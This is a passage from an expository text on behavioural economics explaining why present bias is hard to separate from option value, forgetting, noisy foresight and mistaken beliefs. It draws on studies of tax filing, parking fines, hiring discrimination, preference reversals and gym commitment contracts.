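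The assumption is still unrealistic for many tasks. A person with a busy week may have several days in a row when the task is hard to fit in, and someone waiting for a document can't complete a tax return until it arrives. Differences between people also matter. Suppose 40% of a population pays a fine on the first of three days and everyone else pays on the third. Among people who haven't yet paid, the probability of paying is 40% on the first day, 0% on the second and 100% on the third. No single agent in the model would produce the fall from 40% to 0%, although each of the two types fits the model.

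Under independent draws, even a sophisticated agent with strong present bias never wants an earlier deadline, because an extra day always gives her another chance of a good draw. Refusing an earlier deadline is therefore not evidence against present bias in this setting. However, *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment* (Bisin and Hyndman, 2019) found a robust demand for self-imposed deadlines among students. Those students must have faced something other than independent draws from one distribution, or departed from the model in another way.

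### Asking what people would pay

In the three-day example, the women have identical completion probabilities, but an observer who knows that the penalty is 5 can tell them apart by how much each would pay on the last day to have someone else deal with the ticket. The unbiased woman would pay up to 5, the woman with β = 0.8 up to 4, and the woman with β = 0.5 up to 2.5.

Heidhues and Strack show that the amounts are useful even when the observer does not know the penalty. They suppose that the analyst learns, at the end of each day, the exact monetary value the agent places on continuing with the task. If she is waiting for a better draw, payoffs must vary a lot from day to day, and the value of continuing must drop quickly as the remaining draws run out, whereas it can drop more slowly if she is waiting because of present bias. For a sophisticated agent whose utility is linear in money,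 this reasoning gives a short list of inequalities, and the identified set is all pairs of β and δ that satisfy them. The analyst need not assume a shape for F.

For the unbiased agent with uniform payoffs, the inequalities allow every β between 0.82 and 1.28 after five days of data, even with δ correctly set to 1. That range includes substantial present bias and its opposite. With 20 days of data, the inequalities bound β tightly around 1, but only if the analyst imposes δ = 1. Without that restriction, the analyst still cannot rule out a β of 0.84.

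For daily decisions, δ = 1 is a reasonable assumption, because someone who discounts by 30% a year has a daily δ of about 0.999. The data requirement is harder to meet, since the analyst needs 20 exact valuations and exact completion probabilities. Heidhues and Strack suggest collecting each valuation from a different person, which works only if the people are all alike.

### Parking fines and reminder letters

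The same ambiguity appears in a model of parking fines in *Online Appendices for Reminders Work, But for Whom?* (Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider, 2020). The model is based on New York City's rules, which add late penalties of $10 and $20 after about 30 and 65 days. In the model, effort is zero on a small share of days and otherwise equally likely to take any value up to a maximum.

In one version, an unbiased person finds paying effortless on 3% of days, and on other days the effort is equivalent to losing up to about $730. A naive person with β = 0.8 has almost the same chance of paying on each day if paying is effortless on 3.1% of days and the maximum effort is about $570. Present bias reduces the weight of the penalty by a fifth, and cutting the maximum effort by about a fifth nearly cancels the change. So the problem remains even when the analyst knows the family of distributions and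 has to estimate only two numbers.

Heffetz and colleagues also consider that people may forget a ticket and so not pay it, however easy paying would be that day. In their examples, adjusting the assumed effort of paying can usually account for the effects of forgetting too, unless people forget so quickly that payment rates fall in the weeks between deadlines. The researchers saw no such falls in their data.

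In the model, a reminder affects only people who have forgotten their ticket. It has no effect on someone who remembers the ticket but delays because she is present-biased or waiting for an easier day. Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider (2016), in *Forgetting and Heterogeneity in Task Delay*, studied 6.6 million tickets issued to 2 million people, using a policy change and a field experiment that varied the city's letters. They concluded that forgetting plays a major part in delay, and that the letters worked mostly as reminders, regardless of their content. This evidence does not separate present bias from the option value of waiting, but it shows that an analyst who considers only those two explanations would misread part of the delay.

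### Tax returns and the case for assuming a shape

Martinez, Meier and Sprenger (2017), in *Procrastination in the Field*, offer the most detailed defence of an estimate of present bias that assumes a shape for the distribution of costs. They studied 22,526 low-income people who filed tax returns at free help centres in Boston between 2005 and 2008. All of them were due a refund or owed nothing, and the average refund was about $1,420. The researchers assumed that the random part of the cost of filing follows an extreme-value distribution with a fixed spread.

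Without present bias, the best estimate of δ was 0.536 per day. At that rate, a $1,420 refund arriving in two weeks would be worth about 23 cents today. About 80% more people filed in the last seven days before the deadline than this model predicted. The researchers then set δ almost equal to 1 and the fixed cost of filing to 3, assumed that people are naive, and estimated a β of 0.92. This second model came much closer to the observed rise in filing before the deadline.

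The impatient model has a higher log-likelihood than the present-biased model, −65,402 against −66,023, so the likelihood does not establish present bias. The comparison is uneven, however, because the calculation for the impatient model took people's expectations from actual filing rates, while the calculation for the present-biased model derived them from the model itself. The estimate of β also depends on the assumed cost of filing. Setting the cost to 2, 5 or 10 instead of 3 gives a β of 0.98 or 0.99 and a slightly worse fit.

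Martinez and colleagues also tried to explain late filing without present bias by letting costs vary more. With δ at 0.99 and a spread sixty times as large, the model roughly reproduced the observed pattern. But a typical person would then file ten days before the deadline only if filing that day was $210 cheaper than average. They consider this implausible for people who earn about $9 an hour.

That judgement is sensible, but it is a prior on costs, and how convincing it is depends on the assumption that costs follow an extreme-value distribution. In Heidhues and Strack's model, which has no refunds, a patient and unbiased person can produce any rising pattern of completion before a compulsory deadline, however little their costs vary, provided the cost distribution has the right shape.

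Martinez and colleagues therefore also tested their model on behaviour they had not used to estimate it. In 2008 the US government announced stimulus payments, and its information for taxpayers gave the impression that earlier filers would be paid sooner. Eligible people filed about 1.9 days earlier than expected from the trend in previous years. The present-biased model predicted a shift of 2.3 days, and the impatient model predicted 0.3. The version published in 2023 centres its argument on these predictions, since a model with an extra parameter can easily fit past behaviour better.

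The observed response has a standard error of about one day, so its 95% interval runs from roughly zero to 3.8 days and includes both predictions. The test also compares present bias only with extreme impatience, not with a patient, unbiased person whose costs follow a different distribution. Heidhues and Strack show that this last alternative is very hard to exclude.

A separate experiment with 1,114 of the taxpayers gives more direct support. The researchers offered them choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones, and classified 360 as present-biased. This group filed about 2.6 days later than the others, with a standard error of 1.1 days. The result links late filing to a measure of present bias that doesn't depend on the assumed shape of filing costs, but it doesn't confirm that β is 0.92.

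Heidhues and Strack accept that present bias may be a major cause of last-minute behaviour, but object to inferring it from completion times alone. Their equation for the cutoffs makes it easier to repeat an estimate under different distributions. After Heidhues and Strack circulated a first version of their paper, Martinez and colleagues used the method to check their own results in this way.

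## False beliefs, noisy foresight and preferences

In the deadline models, a person who puts off paying a parking fine knows exactly how likely an easier day is. In the booking example, the women know how much a call to the café improves their chance of a table. Real people can misjudge these probabilities, and a mistaken belief can affect choices in the same way as a preference.

### Probability times utility

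Suppose a doughnut stall opens on half of days. After work, Carla and Dana can each go to a café for a meal worth 3 units of utility, or walk to the stall and get a doughnut if it is open and nothing if it is closed. If one of them thinks the stall is open with probability p, and a doughnut is worth u to her, the expected utility of the walk is p × u. Halving p and doubling u leaves this product, and therefore her choice, unchanged.

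Carla thinks the stall is open 80% of the time and values a doughnut at 5. Dana thinks it is open 40% of the time and values a doughnut at 10. Walking to the stall therefore has an expected value of 4 for both of them, so with softmax noise at α = 1 they both choose it 73% of the time. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) uses two other decision problems to show that different combinations of preferences and expectations can lead to the same choices.

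An observer who knows the value of the café meal and the amount of noise can learn from many such evenings that p × u = 4, provided the woman's belief stays the same. Which values of p and u are most likely then depends on the prior. If p is uniform from 0 to 1 and u is uniform from 0 to 20, the observer is 57% confident that she underestimates how often the stall opens. If the upper limit on u is 10, that confidence is 24%, because the prior rules out the strongest tastes, which go with the lowest values of p.

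A change in payoffs can distinguish the two women. Suppose the stall adds a voucher worth 1 unit to every doughnut. This raises the value of the walk by 0.8 for Carla and 0.4 for Dana, so Carla now chooses the stall 86% of the time and Dana 80%. Dividing the increase in each woman's log-odds of choosing the stall by the value of the voucher gives her p, but the observer has to know what the voucher is worth to her. Some changes in payoffs don't help. Doubling the value of the doughnuts would make the walk worth 8 to both women, and a better meal at the café would also affect them equally.

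Information can also separate them. If both women receive a reliable message that the stall is open today, and believe it, p becomes 1 for both. Carla then compares 5 with 3 and goes to the stall 88% of the time, while Dana compares 10 with 3 and almost always goes. An observer can now infer u directly from their choices.

### The food-truck experiments

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments in which someone has to turn a corner to see what is there. In the main example, a student leaves his office to get lunch from a Korean, Lebanese or Mexican food truck, but the campus has only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to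 the Korean one. Participants concluded that he liked Mexican food best and Lebanese food least, and that he had probably expected to find the Mexican truck, which wasn't on campus that day.

The researchers' model gives the same result by inverse planning. The student has a utility for each truck, and each step he takes slightly reduces his total utility. He starts with probabilities for what is in the far spot, updates them as he sees more, and chooses actions with softmax noise. The observer's prior is approximately uniform over grids of possible utilities and initial beliefs.

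The model also calculates what the student can see from each point on his path, given the buildings that block his view. This lets the observer separate the student's beliefs from his desires. Until he rounds the corner, his walk depends on both what he wants and what he expects to find. Once he can see the far spot, he knows what is there, so his next move depends only on his tastes and the distances. He turns back, which shows that he prefers Korean food to Lebanese. The observer can then reinterpret the first part of the walk, because the student probably wouldn't have made the detour in the hope of finding a truck he likes less than the one he passed.

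We can infer less from the walk about how strong his belief and desire were. To simplify, suppose the detour lowers his utility by 1 unit. Let p be his initial probability that the Mexican truck is there, and let G be how much more utility he gets from it than from the Korean one. He makes the detour if p × G is greater than 1. A confident student with a mild preference and a doubtful student with a strong one could both meet this condition.

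Suppose that p is uniform from 0 to 1, G is uniform from 0 to some upper limit, and the student makes no random errors. If the limit on G is 2, the observer can be certain that the student thought the Mexican truck was more likely than not to be there. The probability that he thought so falls to 64% with a limit of 10 and to 52% with a limit of 100. The observer's conclusion about what the student believed therefore depends heavily on the prior over what he wants.

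If the far spot is empty, the student never gets the chance to turn down a truck. Baker and colleagues report that in this case both their model and their participants made little distinction between Mexican and Lebanese food, either in what he preferred or in what he expected to find. The model starts by treating the two trucks alike, and nothing in his walk favours one over the other.

In the first experiment, 16 participants watched short animations of such walks and rated the agent's desires and initial beliefs on seven-point scales. The researchers analysed 73 scenarios, excluding five that did not fit a rational agent. They compared the ratings with the predictions of their full model and three simpler ones. The first assumes that the agent always knows where the trucks are, and the second assumes that walking carries no penalty. The third leaves out mental states and predicts the ratings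 from the direction of movement, using weights fitted to the participants' answers. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and the average human judgement on scenarios not used for fitting.

| Model | Desires | Initial beliefs | Cart locations (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
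| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Direction of movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The model that assumes an all-knowing agent can explain a detour to a truck that the student then rejects only as a random error. It therefore fails to predict people's judgements about beliefs and predicts their judgements about desires less accurately. This is the best evidence in the study that people infer beliefs and desires jointly.

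The 0.78 for beliefs is weaker evidence for the full model than it looks, because the movement model does equally well without representing beliefs. However, the movement model's predictions mostly fall into two clusters, and it does worst of the four models on desires. The full model also correctly predicts that small differences in the layout affect judgements about beliefs more than judgements about desires. In the simplified version, a longer detour requires a higher p for any given G, which may explain this difference.

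The second experiment removed the trade-off by telling its 176 participants what the agent preferred. They learned that he liked Afghan food more than Burmese and Burmese more than Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. They could see his path but not the carts, and had to work out where each cart was. Knowing his preferences let them infer from his path what he had seen. In one case, he looked at the north spot, went on until he could see the west spot, and then returned north to eat. Participants overwhelmingly placed the Burmese cart in the north and the Afghan cart in the west, which would explain his path if the Afghan cart was closed.

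As in the restaurant study, human judgement is the only standard here. The nearly uniform priors suited the task because the researchers shuffled the names of the trucks between scenarios, so participants had no reason to expect one truck more than another. Someone who works on a real campus might know that the Mexican truck comes every Tuesday, and would need a different prior.

The model also leaves out present bias. If the student had passed the Korean truck out of resolve and then gone back out of temptation, the model could still attribute his return only to what he saw or to chance. Evans and colleagues allowed for both false beliefs and temptation, and in their noodle-shop case the observer could not tell which had caused the detour. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that people may assume too much rationality in others, an error that their model would share.

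### Patient people with a blurred view of the future

*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) shows that imperfect information can even produce the hyperbolic discount curve. The people in its model are perfectly patient, meaning they value a unit of utility equally whenever it comes. But they can't tell exactly how good a future experience will be, and the further away it is, the less clearly they can imagine it.

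Suppose a woman considers an experience with true utility u at delay t. She imagines it and gets a signal s = u + ε, where the error ε is normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ_ε² · t, which grows in proportion to the delay. She also knows from her past that the utility of such experiences has mean μ and variance σ_u².

Bayes' rule tells her to average the signal and μ, weighting each by one over its variance:

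E[u | s] = [ s/(σ_ε² t) + μ/σ_u² ] / [ 1/(σ_ε² t) + 1/σ_u² ]

Call the weight on the signal D(t). It is the signal's term divided by the sum of the two:

D(t) = [ 1/(σ_ε² t) ] / [ 1/(σ_ε² t) + 1/σ_u² ]

Multiplying the top and bottom by σ_ε² t gives

D(t) = 1/(1 + αt), where α = σ_ε²/σ_u²

This α compares the noise in her foresight with the usual variation between experiences, and is unrelated to the softmax parameter. Her estimate is μ + D(t)(s − μ). Since the errors average out to zero, her average estimate is μ + D(t)(u − μ), and if μ is zero this is

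u/(1 + αt)

That is the formula for hyperbolic discounting, with α in place of k. The woman shrinks her estimate of a distant reward because she trusts her forecast of it less.

This explains why the woman heads for the café but stops for a doughnut on the way. Suppose the doughnut is worth 10 and the café meal 15, with α = 1 per step. When the doughnut is two steps away and the café three, her average estimates are 10/3 = 3.33 for the doughnut and 15/4 = 3.75 for the meal, so she prefers the café. At the doughnut counter, with the café one step further on, the estimates are 10 and 7.5, so her preference reverses without any impatience or loss of self-control.

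The reversal is only a tendency, because her signals vary. If σ_u is 10 and the errors for the two meals are independent, she prefers the café 53% of the time from a distance and the doughnut 69% of the time at the counter. This randomness does not distinguish her from a discounter, since discounters also make noisy choices. Gabaix and Laibson imagine a "confused social scientist" who fits a discounting model with normally distributed errors to the choices of these patient people. They prove that the scientist's estimated discount function will be exactly D(t) when immediate rewards carry no noise. The fitted model also reproduces every choice probability, so the scientist cannot detect the mistake by checking the fit.

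The discount curve is hyperbolic only if the variance of the error grows in proportion to the delay. To produce a discount function D(t), the variance must be σ_u² × (1/D(t) − 1). For a β-δ agent with β = 0.8 and δ = 1, the variance is zero for the present and 0.25σ_u² at every later time. Exponential discounting requires the variance to grow exponentially, which Gabaix and Laibson consider implausible.

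When μ is not zero, the two explanations can predict different choices. Discounting shrinks every future value towards zero, whereas noisy foresight moves it towards μ, the average for its kind. If café meals are worth 1 on average, a poor one worth 0.5 will look better in advance than it does at the time. In Gabaix and Laibson's example, a driver is approaching a pothole. Swerving lowers the driver's utility by 2, and hitting this pothole would lower it by 4, but hitting a pothole usually lowers it by only 1. If the driver gives the distant view a weight of one tenth, the average estimate of the damage is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3. This is less than 2, so the driver doesn't swerve.

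Better information can also separate noisy foresight from discounting. Suppose a detailed description of the café meal cuts the variance of the woman's error to a quarter, so that α falls from 1 to 0.25. At the doughnut counter, her average estimate of the café meal rises from 7.5 to 12, and she will usually walk on. A woman who discounts with k = 1 and already knows how good the meal is will still value it at 7.5. The description won't help her, though a route that avoids the doughnuts might.

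Gabaix and Laibson cite an intervention of this kind by Liebman and Luttmer. When older workers learned how much their Social Security payments would rise if they retired later, the share still working a year later was four percentage points higher. They also cite research in which monkeys discounted rewards by about 10% per second in an abstract computer task but very little in a similar task that resembled foraging. A fixed taste for the present would not easily explain that difference. But Gabaix and Laibson accept that noisy foresight can exist alongside true discounting, and choices may then show only the combined effect. If a reward one step away counts for half its value, a person might discount it by 50%, or discount it by 20% with noise causing the rest of the reduction.

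Their model also predicts that people will never pay to restrict their own later choices. The woman expects her later self to have the same tastes and a clearer view, so she has no reason to limit what that self can choose. A naive present-biased person sees no need for commitment either. Demand for commitment would therefore count against noisy foresight as the whole explanation, but a lack of demand would not rule out naive present bias.

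### Assuming that beliefs are correct

Economists usually avoid these ambiguities by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong identifying assumption. In Bayesian terms, it is a prior that gives the correct belief a probability of one.

At the doughnut stall, an economist who made this assumption would set p to 0.5, the share of days on which the stall opens. Since p × u is 4, they would conclude that both women value a doughnut at 8. Carla actually values it at 5 and Dana at 10, but the model would still fit their ordinary choices perfectly.

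The error would show up on days when a message says the stall is open. The economist would expect Carla to go there 99% of the time, but she goes only 88% of the time. If the economist had started out 95% sure that Carla's beliefs were correct, and the only alternative was the belief and taste she actually has, about 12 such days would bring the odds to even. If the economist had started out 100% sure, no number of days would change that, and the economist would have to blame a change in her tastes or some other part of the model.

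Some machine-learning methods make the same assumption less visibly. "Model-free" inverse reinforcement learning works directly from records of what people did and what happened next, without estimating how likely each outcome was. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods implicitly treat what happened as what people expected to happen. A researcher can therefore assume that people have no false beliefs without writing down a model of belief.

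The assumption is more plausible for people with a lot of experience. If Carla goes to the stall every week, she will notice that it is closed more often than she thought. But experience doesn't always correct beliefs, even among experts. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server wants only to win the game. Because they had fixed the reward and put some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could infer what servers believed about the effects of different serves. They concluded that distorted beliefs explain why servers don't always choose the best serve.

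Manski recommends asking people for their subjective probabilities instead of assuming them. If Carla and Dana honestly answered 80% and 40%, the observer could recover their tastes by dividing 4 by each probability.

### Prejudice and mistaken beliefs in hiring

Economists who study discrimination face the same problem. An employer who hires fewer women may dislike employing them, or may believe that they are less productive. Researchers have often tried to separate these explanations by comparing hiring decisions with actual productivity. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) shows that researchers who rely on this comparison can mistake an employer's false belief for prejudice.

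In their model, an employer sees a test score and hires an applicant if her estimated productivity is above a threshold. The estimate is a weighted average of her score and what the employer believes about the average productivity of her group. In one of their numerical examples, the score an applicant needs is

required score = 1.25 × threshold − 0.25 × believed group average

An employer who sets a threshold of 6 for men and believes their average is 5 requires a score of 6.25 from them. Suppose the same employer requires 6.75 from women. This could be because the employer sets a higher threshold of 6.4 for women and believes their average is also 5, or because the employer sets the same threshold of 6 and believes women average only 3.

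Suppose that women actually average 4.5. A researcher who assumes that the employer knows this will calculate a threshold of 6.3 for women and report prejudice. If the employer believes that the average is 3, there is no prejudice, and correcting the belief would remove most of the difference in treatment. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination published in ten leading economics journals between 1990 and 2018. Nearly half tested whether discrimination came from tastes or beliefs, but only seven tested whether the beliefs were accurate.

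One solution is to show employers more scores from the same kind of test, so that their beliefs about the group matter less. In the example, an employer who sees one score requires it to be 0.5 higher for women than for men under either explanation. With four scores, the gap falls to about 0.43 if the employer has a higher threshold for women, but to about 0.13 if the employer only underestimates them. The additional scores have to be of the same kind because an employer may think other evidence is more informative for one group than for the other.

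Bohren and colleagues also measured beliefs directly in an experiment. They had 589 people in the United States and India answer 50 maths questions. Another 577 people, acting as employers, each saw 20 profiles of these workers and made wage offers. An employer who hired a worker earned one cent for each correct answer, minus the wage. The employers then estimated the average scores of different groups. In the table, wage gaps are in cents and score gaps are in correct answers. The last two columns subtract the actual and believed score gaps, respectively, from the wage gap. The remainder is what a researcher would attribute to preference in each case.

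| Comparison | Gap in wage offers | Actual gap in scores | Believed gap in scores | Preference, if beliefs are assumed correct | Preference, using measured beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans minus Indians | −2.14 | 0.65 | −2.72 | −2.79 | 0.58 |
| Men minus women | 1.05 | 3.32 | 1.89 | −2.27 | −0.84 |
| Younger minus older workers | 0.54 | 0.37 | 1.84 | 0.17 | −1.30 |

Employers offered Americans lower wages than Indians, although the Americans scored slightly higher, by a margin that could easily be due to chance. A researcher who assumed that the employers' beliefs were correct would find a prejudice against Americans. But the employers believed that Indians scored 2.72 points higher, which is more than enough to explain the wage gap. Accounting for employers' actual beliefs also shrinks the estimated gender preference by more than half and reveals an age preference that the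 standard method would have missed.

The remaining preferences are less certain than the table suggests, because the subtraction assumes that employers offer one cent more for every extra correct answer they expect. If they offered only 0.79 cents more, their beliefs would account for the nationality gap exactly.

People might also report beliefs that justify the offers they have just made. The researchers paid half of the employers for accurate estimates, and these employers gave nearly the same answers as the rest. The researchers then told all the employers the true averages and asked for offers to ten more workers. The advantage for Indians fell by half, from 2.14 cents to 1.07. The gap between men and women grew from 1.05 to 1.69 cents, because employers had underestimated the real difference in scores.

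Bohren and colleagues conclude that inaccurate beliefs caused most of the initial discrimination. They did not measure beliefs again after giving the information, so the remaining 1.07 cents could reflect a preference for Indian workers or inaccurate beliefs that employers had only partly corrected.

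## Choices that separate bias from preference

When Bohren and colleagues told employers the true test scores, prejudiced and misinformed employers had reason to respond differently. Separating present bias from taste also requires a choice that the two explanations predict differently, and a single choice of lunch or filing date is seldom enough. Researchers therefore ask people to choose twice, let them restrict their later choices, or give them the same problem without the delay.

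### Choosing again when the date arrives

If a woman values a doughnut at 10 and a café meal at 15, and does not discount future rewards, she prefers the café whether lunch is a month or a minute away. Stable undiscounted utility cannot explain her choosing the café in advance and the doughnut on the day, unless she made a mistake. Exponential discounting cannot explain it either, so a preference reversal is evidence against both, provided nothing else changed between the two choices.

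Researchers can look for reversals on a single day by asking people to choose between two near rewards and between two distant ones. They can also ask about the distant pair in advance and again when its date arrives. The two tests agree only if a person's attitude to delay is the same on both days, which Halevy (2015) calls time invariance in *Time Consistency*. He ran both tests on first-year economics students in Vancouver.

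The students chose between $100 and a sum from $99 to $110 a week later, once for payments starting that day and once for payments starting in four weeks. Four weeks later, they chose again between $100 at once and a larger sum in a week. Halevy recorded how much each student wanted for waiting in each case. He analysed 117 students in this experiment and 59 in another version, where the students returned after five weeks without knowing that they would face the same choice.

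| Same answer for near and distant payments on the first day | Same answer when the date arrived | Main experiment | Without warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 41 | 22 |
| No | Yes | 15 | 3 |
| Yes | No | 25 | 12 |
| No | No | 36 | 22 |

In the main experiment, the single-day test would have missed 25 of the 61 students who changed their minds and wrongly flagged 15 of the 56 who did not. Only three students fitted the textbook pattern of being equally biased towards the present on both days, and five did in the other version.

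Of the 61 students who changed their minds, 37 became less willing to wait and 24 became more willing. If random changes are equally likely in either direction, about 24 of the 37 were random, which leaves 13 to be explained by present bias or some other cause. An observer who saw one student become less willing to wait could then put the probability of present bias at no more than about 35%. Even those 13 may be due to chance, since a 37 to 24 split does not differ significantly from an even one.

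Distrust can also look like present bias. Suppose a student thinks there is a 5% chance that the experimenter will never hand over any later payment. He takes $100 today over $104 next week, because the $104 is worth $98.80 to him on average. He still prefers $104 in five weeks to $100 in four, because the same doubt applies to both. On the first day, his answers match those of someone with a β of 0.95. If he trusts the experimenter by week four, he still waits for the $104, as planned. Halevy suggests that such doubts could explain the students who answered differently for near and distant payments but did not change their minds.

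A shortage of cash can make people change their minds even without present bias. For example, a student who planned to wait may take $100 at once if they need money in week four. In the main experiment, 25 students took every immediate payment in at least one list that offered immediate payments. These 25 included 18 of the 37 students who became less willing to wait. *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting* (2015) concludes that neither test alone can identify hyperbolic discounting when people are short of cash.

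### New information between the two choices

People may also learn something between the two choices that changes what they want. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, which economists often cite as a classic reversal, about 50% of participants chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only about 20% did when they could choose again on the day. *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) shows that people without present bias could produce these figures.

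In their example, each person has a 20% chance of feeling gorged on the day, in which case she prefers the healthy snack by 5 units of utility. Otherwise she prefers the unhealthy one by 1 unit. Someone who does not know in advance how she will feel should choose the healthy snack, because 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. If 38% of people do not know in advance and the rest do, about 50% choose the healthy snack in advance and 20% choose it on the day. About 30% switch to the unhealthy snack, and nobody switches the other way.

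Strack and Taubinsky prove that, with two options, data of this kind rule out unbiased choice only if people who preferred one option in advance always prefer the other on the day. The same holds for options along one scale, such as hours of work, if people have a single favourite on the day and like options less the further they are from it. The researcher must also know the complete ranking in advance. Strack and Taubinsky know of no study that found such a complete reversal.

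The proof works because a few people with very strong preferences on the day can outweigh everyone else in the advance calculation. If a share q of people still want the healthy snack on the day, they outweigh the others only if they want it more than (1 − q)/q times as strongly as the others want the unhealthy one. That is 4 times for a share of 20% and 99 times for a share of 1%. An observer whose prior makes such strong preferences rare can reasonably favour present bias before everyone has switched to the unhealthy snack, but that conclusion depends on the prior as well as on the snack choices.

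Estimates of β are just as sensitive to what people learn. In another example by Strack and Taubinsky, someone plans to do half of a job on each of two dates. On the first date, she does 45% of the job on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Researchers usually assume that the difficulty of working varies independently on the two dates, with the same distribution, and that she learns both difficulties on the first date. If the disutility of effort rises with the square of the work, these assumptions give a β of 0.82. Other assumptions about the two difficulties fit the same data exactly and give values from 0.56 to 1.53. If the disutility rises with the cube, the range is 0.15 to 8.17.

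Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by asking for prices as well as choices. Suppose a woman says in advance that she would pay $1, at a later date, to get the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, she would pay $5 for the healthy snack 20% of the time and $1 for the unhealthy one 80% of the time. Her average price for the healthy snack is then 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1, or $0.20. If she were unbiased, her average price on the day would still be $1, because good and bad surprises cancel out.

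Augenblick and Rabin applied this approach to work by asking people how much later pay they wanted for extra tasks. If someone with a β of 0.8 asks for $8 when deciding in advance, she will ask for $10 on average when the work is immediate. The method assumes that the value of the later money is known and stays the same. Strack and Taubinsky consider this plausible for small sums paid far enough in the future that nothing people learn between the two requests changes the money's value to them.

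Prices do not separate present bias from false beliefs. A woman who underestimated how tiring the work would be asks for a higher price when she has to start, as a present-biased woman does. Strack and Taubinsky count such mistakes as departures from the unbiased model, so rejecting that model does not show which departure occurred.

Changing circumstances seem to matter a great deal. Sadoff and colleagues twice measured people's tendency to switch to less healthy food, and found correlations between 0.2 and 0.33 across the two measurements. Strack and Taubinsky infer that stable differences between people explain only 4% to 11% of the variation in switching. But this figure would not capture a bias that everyone shared equally.

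### Paying to restrict a later choice

Suppose exercise has an immediate utility of −6 and a later benefit of 10, and a woman has a β of 0.5 and a δ of 1. The day before, both the effort and the benefit lie in the future, so going to the gym is worth 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2 to her. On the day, it is worth −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1, so she stays at home.

Suppose she can sign a contract that makes her pay a penalty of 3 units later if she doesn't go. On the day, staying at home is then worth −1.5, so she goes. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she will go only with the contract, and would pay a later fee of up to 4 units for it. A naive woman expects to go anyway, and someone without present bias does go anyway, so neither would pay. Paying for a contract therefore points to a person who knows she is present-biased.

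A partly naive woman may sign a contract that is too weak. If she expects her β to be 0.55, she thinks going will be worth −0.5 and a penalty of 1 will feel like −0.55, which is just enough to make her go. On the day, her β is 0.5, so going is worth −1 and the penalty feels like −0.5, and she stays at home and pays. In *When Commitment Fails*, John offered low-income people a savings account with a penalty they chose themselves for missing instalments, and 55% of the clients defaulted. People who scored higher on measures of sophisticated hyperbolic discounting were less likely to open an account or to default, but tended to choose larger penalties.

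People may also accept a contract by mistake. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went often enough over the next four weeks. The conditional payment has no financial advantage, so the only reason to choose it should be the incentive to exercise. When it required 8 visits, 64% of participants chose it, compared with 49% for 12 visits and 32% for 16.

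The researchers also offered participants $80 on condition that they stayed below each threshold, and 27% to 34% accepted. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less, though nobody can use both for self-control. The researchers found no sign that participants had confused the two kinds of contract or stopped paying attention. They attribute part of the demand to random errors in judging what a contract is worth. If few people would gain from a contract, such errors lead to more mistaken acceptances than mistaken refusals.

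Suppose 30% of people unaware of any present bias would accept a contract by mistake. Even if every sophisticated person accepted, acceptance would multiply the odds that someone is sophisticated by only 1/0.3, or 3.3. An observer who started with a probability of 20% would end at about 45%. The study suggests that the real evidence is weaker, since take-up had little relation to other measures of awareness. Demand for contracts to exercise more also fell when the researchers made participants more aware that they overestimated their visits.

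Carrera and colleagues therefore prefer to measure how people want to behave, how they expect to behave and how they do behave. They point out that all three agree for a time-consistent person. A sophisticated person correctly expects to fall short of what she wants, while a partly naive person falls further short than she expects.

Forecasts and attendance records supply two of these measures. The researchers measured what people want by asking how much they would pay for a small reward per visit. Someone who expects to go eight times should value an extra $1 per visit at about $8. If she offers more, she also values the push to go more often. On average, participants valued that push at $1.78 per extra visit.

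From these data, the researchers estimated an average β of 0.55 and an average β̂, the β that people expect of themselves, of 0.84. The method needs forecasts and prices at several levels of reward, and it needs random changes in the actual reward to show how attendance responds. It also attributes excessive forecasts to naivety about present bias. A member who overestimated her free time would also forecast too much attendance, so a false belief about her schedule could account for some of the gap.

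### Measuring what money is worth

Most of these experiments use money because researchers know the amounts. But Andersen, Harrison and colleagues emphasise in *Discounting Behavior* (2014) that discount rates apply to utility, and doubling an amount of money usually less than doubles its utility. Ignoring this makes people look more impatient than they are.

Suppose a man is indifferent between $100 now and $125 in a year. If his utility is proportional to money, his discount rate is 25% a year. If it is proportional to the square root of money, the two sums are worth 10 and 11.18 to him, and his discount rate is only 11.8%. In this second case, wrongly assuming that utility is proportional to money also exaggerates any present bias, making a true β of 0.9 look like 0.81, but it doesn't create bias where there is none, because a β of 1 still looks like 1.

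To correct estimated discount rates for the declining value of extra money, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008), in *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences*, gave Danish adults choices between lotteries and choices between earlier and later payments. The lottery choices show how quickly that value declines, because someone for whom it declines quickly prefers a safe payment to a gamble with the same average payout. The correction reduced the estimated discount rate from about 25% a year to about 10%. It assumes that the value of extra money declines in the same way whether people are choosing between lotteries or between payment dates.

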